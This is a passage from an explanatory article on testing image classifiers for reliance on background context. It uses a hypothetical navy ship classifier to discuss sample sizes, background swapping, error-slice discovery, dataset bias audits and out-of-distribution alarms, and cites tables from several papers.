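The navy should then report accuracy separately for each group. If the classifier makes no mistakes on about 300 photographs from a group, the navy can claim an error rate under 1% for that group at 95% confidence, as calculated earlier. The navy needs more photographs to make that claim if the classifier makes a few mistakes.

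| Mistakes in the group | Photographs needed to claim under 5% error | Photographs needed to claim under 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The navy has to choose the number of photographs in advance, since it could otherwise keep adding photographs until the result looked good. A good classifier will often fail the smallest test, which requires labelling 299 photographs without a mistake. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing it, compared with a 46% chance of passing a test that allows three mistakes in 773 photographs.

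These figures hold only if the photographs are independent, and 300 pictures of one frigate taken on one afternoon are closer to one test than to 300. The figures also apply only if the navy tests a single classifier. If it tests five, each with a true error rate of 1%, and their mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will classify all 299 photographs correctly.

A group can score low for reasons other than its context. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises checking that the subsets of a test set do not differ unexpectedly in other ways. For example, the mix of slide scanners should not depend on the patients' age. If the navy took all its photographs of its own ships abroad with one old camera, the camera might explain the low score.

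A good score for a group can hide a failure in part of it. The classifier might be 95% accurate on the navy's own ships abroad but wrong about every one photographed at night, and the navy would not notice unless it had recorded what time each photo was taken.

### Swapping the background

If the navy suspects that the waters affect the classifier but never recorded which waters each photograph shows, it can cut each of its own ships out of its photograph and paste it onto a different stretch of home waters, then onto foreign waters. Both versions are pasted, as in *Noise or Signal*, so the difference between their error rates measures the effect of the scenery. If the classifier's label changes to "foreign" for 3% of the ships against another home coast and 30% against a foreign coast, the scenery accounts for about 27 percentage points.

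Researchers can also keep the scene and change the object. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace objects in COCO photographs, producing 97,722 new images. They then used vision-language models to label whether each new object belonged in its scene. Such models also have trouble with unexpected objects, as *ORIC* showed, so a person should check some of the labels before relying on them.

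A swap tests only the context that someone thought to swap. Much of the remaining context stays with the cut-out ship, including the light on the hull, the haze in front of it and the camera's colour cast. Real photographs of the missing combination avoid this problem, and a few are enough to reveal a severe failure. If the classifier misclassifies half of own ships abroad, the chance that it makes no mistakes on ten independent photographs of them is about 1 in 1,000.

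### Searching for groups of errors

A developer who doesn't suspect a specific failure can search the classifier's mistakes for a pattern. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a group of examples whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a set amount, and which have enough in common for a person to interpret the group. The search needs separate validation data because a deep network usually makes almost no mistakes on its training data. JTT also collects mistakes, but uses them to retrain the network instead of describing them to a person.

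*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) searches for groups of errors using a network that first predicts properties a person can name, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the label from those properties. When the network is wrong, the method changes one predicted property at a time to find which ones affect the label most. It then clusters the mistakes by those properties and describes each cluster by the properties that best distinguish it.

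They compared this method with five others on datasets with known error groups, such as waterbirds on land. For each group, they took the best-matching cluster and counted how many of its ten most typical pictures belonged to the group. The table gives the average share, with every method applied to the same kind of network.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) |
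|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 83% | 84% | 91% |
| Domino | 62% | 64% | 86% |
| GEORGE | 18% | 41% | 84% |
| *HiBug2* (2025) | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| K-means clustering | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| Spotlight | 0% | 10% | 13% |

CB-SLICE's scores are high partly because its evaluation used information that a developer may not have. For Waterbirds, the list of properties included the background, so someone had already thought of the context that mattered. The researchers also used the known groups to pick the best-matching cluster, whereas a developer would have to look through all the clusters without knowing which one mattered. *HiBug2* points out that the field has no standard evaluation, and that real error groups come with no list of correct answers.

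People can also misread the clusters. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that different users formed different hypotheses from the same group of pictures. Even when a description matched most of the pictures in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all pictures matching that description. A developer who thinks a cluster means "ships in fog" should therefore collect new photographs of ships in fog and score the classifier on them.

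In *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019) look for rare pictures instead of mistakes. They count how often each neuron in the second-to-last layer is active for training pictures of each class. A new picture gets a low score if the neurons it activates were rarely active for training pictures of the class the network predicts. On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 11.2% of the pictures with unusually low scores, compared with 0.87% of all pictures.

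The researchers then showed small groups of volunteers the 25 lowest-scoring and 25 highest-scoring fours. Eight of the nine groups noticed that the low-scoring fours had a closed, triangular top, and only 6% of the fours in the training data had that shape. For photographs of cats, the low scores pointed to light-coloured cats, which were also rare in training, while a random sample of misclassified cats showed no clear pattern.

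This method could still miss a complete reliance on context. A classifier that looked only at the water would label one of the country's own ships "foreign" if it were photographed abroad, and would activate the neurons that are usually active for foreign ships, so the photograph would get a high score. A search for errors would easily find such photographs if the validation data contained enough of them, but it can't find a combination that is missing from the data. OODSelect has a similar limitation because it needs labelled pictures from the new place. It also needs hundreds of trained models.

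### Auditing the data for properties that predict the label

A developer can also look for possible shortcuts before training a classifier. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces an audit called G-AUDIT, which scores every recorded property of the data on utility and detectability. Utility measures how much the property reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a network can recognise the property from the picture. A property that scores high on both could be a shortcut.

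Utility is the mutual information between the property $A$ and the label $Y$, with a correction for chance:

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the property is known. Half the ships in the archive are the navy's own, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Knowing which waters a ship is in reduces the uncertainty to 0.08 bits, so the utility of the waters without the correction is 0.92.

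To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the property from the picture, then calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. In a case like the navy's, they would train one network on pictures of the navy's own ships and another on pictures of foreign ships. A single network could predict "home waters" from the hull of one of the navy's own ships, which would make the waters seem detectable even if the network could not detect them directly.

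Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with the label "malignant" or "benign".

| Property | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

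Year and image size had the highest combined scores. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the network must have inferred the original size from something else in the image. Size and year may be proxies for the type of camera or the clinic.

Ignoring the correction for chance, a mark has a utility of 0.05 if it agrees with an evenly split label 63% of the time. To measure how much harm such a link could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the pictures, trained classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on pictures in which the mark always indicated the wrong label. At the utilities measured for year and image size, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough worst case, because the camera used would seldom indicate the wrong label for every picture.

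An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified nearly invisible marks that its developers had inserted into medical images. But neither version shows whether a property is a legitimate clue. A hull's shape would also score highly on both measures, so someone who knows the subject has to interpret the results.

The audit covers only recorded properties. If doctors tended to place a ruler beside suspicious lesions, a classifier could learn to rely on rulers, but the audit of the skin photographs would not show it because rulers were not among the properties it scored. The audit also left out every picture with a missing entry. A classifier can still work less well for some people when a property has a utility of zero. Skin colour gave no information about the label, but a classifier trained on few pictures of dark skin could still do badly on them.

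### Classifiers that agree in training and disagree elsewhere

The water classifier and the hull classifier give the same answers on nearly every photograph in the archive. If the navy had both, it could run them on unlabelled photographs from abroad and look at the ones where the two disagreed. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a way to produce such classifiers without knowing in advance what distinguishes them.

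The method trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled training data. On a separate set of unlabelled pictures, the method penalises each pair of heads when one head's answers help to predict the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could then reverse all of another head's answers while using the same features. If the task is to tell cows from camels, one head may learn to classify the animal and another the background, and the two will then disagree about a cow in the desert.

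In a demonstration for the company Aligned AI, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman applied the idea to the story of the tanks and the weather. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests on dark days, and trained a CLIP model to tell them apart. It separated the training pictures perfectly but did badly on unlabelled pictures where tanks and brightness were less closely linked. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fitted the training data and sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly. The two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show that the first relied on brightness.

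The demonstration is weak evidence that the method would work on an unknown shortcut, because the researchers created this one themselves and published neither accuracy figures nor the details of the algorithm. But it shows why it is worth labelling the pictures on which two classifiers disagree. With only two possible labels, exactly one of the classifiers is right about each of these pictures. If neither were better than the other on them, the chance that the same one would be right about ten in a row would be 1 in 512. The navy could therefore choose between the two with very few labels.

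The unlabelled photographs must include cases in which the hull and the waters indicate different labels. If they show only own ships at home and foreign ships abroad, training does not push the heads to separate these two features. The heads might also disagree while all relying on context, with one using the waters and another the camera.

### Alarms for unfamiliar pictures

The navy could also install an alarm that scores each incoming picture for familiarity and sends those with low scores to a person. To compare alarms, researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures pass, then measure how many unfamiliar pictures also pass.

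Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds had their usual background. They tested a detector for unfamiliar pictures on scenes of land or water without a bird, and on pictures of unrelated things such as house numbers.

| Birds on their usual background | Missed: familiar scenery, no bird | Missed: unrelated pictures |
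|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The alarm missed far more of the pictures with familiar scenery than of the house numbers. A spurious correlation can't be the whole reason, because the alarm missed 60% of these pictures even when the background was not correlated with the bird. They may look more like the training pictures than house numbers do. The rise from 60% to 74% is only slightly larger than the usual variation between training runs.

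Reliance on context does raise confidence, though. In the navy's archive, 99% of the photographs taken in home waters show own ships. A picture of empty home waters has no hull to count for or against "own", so a classifier that has learned the archive's pattern will answer "own" with 99% confidence. In a photograph of an own ship abroad, the hull counts towards "own" and the waters towards "foreign", so the classifier's confidence may be much lower. An alarm based on confidence could therefore flag the photograph of the ship and miss the one of empty sea. In the Waterbirds experiment, the networks labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird". Ming and colleagues prove that, in their model, a classifier that uses context can give some inputs without a valid object any level of confidence.

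Other alarms measure how far a picture's features are from those of the training pictures. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 alarms on pictures that have a familiar context but no object from any of the classifier's classes. The paper's method, SPROD, splits each class's training pictures into groups according to how a simple classifier mislabels them. It then measures the distance from a new picture's features to the centre of the nearest group. The table shows the share of unfamiliar pictures that three of the alarms missed.

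| Training data | Classifier's confidence | Distance to nearest training pictures | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| UrbanCars | 97.3% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 74.1% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Animals in eight kinds of background | 83.8% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| CelebA | 98.7% | 94.4% | 93.7% |

Measuring distance almost solves the problem on Waterbirds but hardly helps on CelebA, where the labels are hair colours and the unfamiliar pictures show bald men. It misses 93.7% of those pictures, barely better than the 95% that an alarm scoring pictures at random would miss. Perhaps this is because everything in the picture except the hair is familiar. Zohrabi and colleagues also found on Waterbirds that training the network further on the dataset generally made the alarms worse. A navy might therefore do better to base its alarm on a general pre-trained network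 than on its own adapted classifier.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no small change will fix alarms based on a classifier's confidence or on an image's distance from the training data. Confidence measures how strongly the classifier favours one known label over the others, not whether any of them applies. Distance depends on which features the classifier has learned. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it could tell apart without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they used a standard distance measure to detect dogs, the AUC was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

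One of its own ships in unfamiliar waters, where the correct label is "own", is a bigger concern for the navy than an empty sea. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested alarms on whether they caught the classifier's mistakes. It ranked pictures by alarm score and averaged the classifier's error rate on the accepted pictures over all possible thresholds. On wildlife pictures from new cameras, the average was 7.1% for an alarm based on plain confidence and 17.0% for one based on distance, with the same type of network. The distance alarm did slightly better when a network trained on house numbers was tested on pictures of animals and vehicles (4.9% against 5.3%), but slightly worse in the reverse case (41.0% against 40.4%).

 

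A classifier's own confidence may be the better alarm for known objects in new places, but it can't catch mistakes that the classifier makes confidently. The water classifier would confidently call a country's own ship "foreign" when it was abroad. Research on ships has so far looked at a different problem. In *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods*, Ward, Borden and colleagues (2021) tested such alarms on rare classes of vessel in synthetic overhead images, not on known ships in unfamiliar waters.

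### Contexts that nobody has collected

Suppose the fleet is sent into Arctic ice, the archive has no pictures of ice, and nobody has thought to make any. The navy then can't hold out ice, swap it in or find it among past mistakes, and it has no pictures of ice on which to compare two classifiers. An alarm might still go off when the first pictures arrive, but the results on CelebA show that it might not. The navy would learn more by having people check a random sample of the classifier's answers, including confident ones, in the first days of each deployment.
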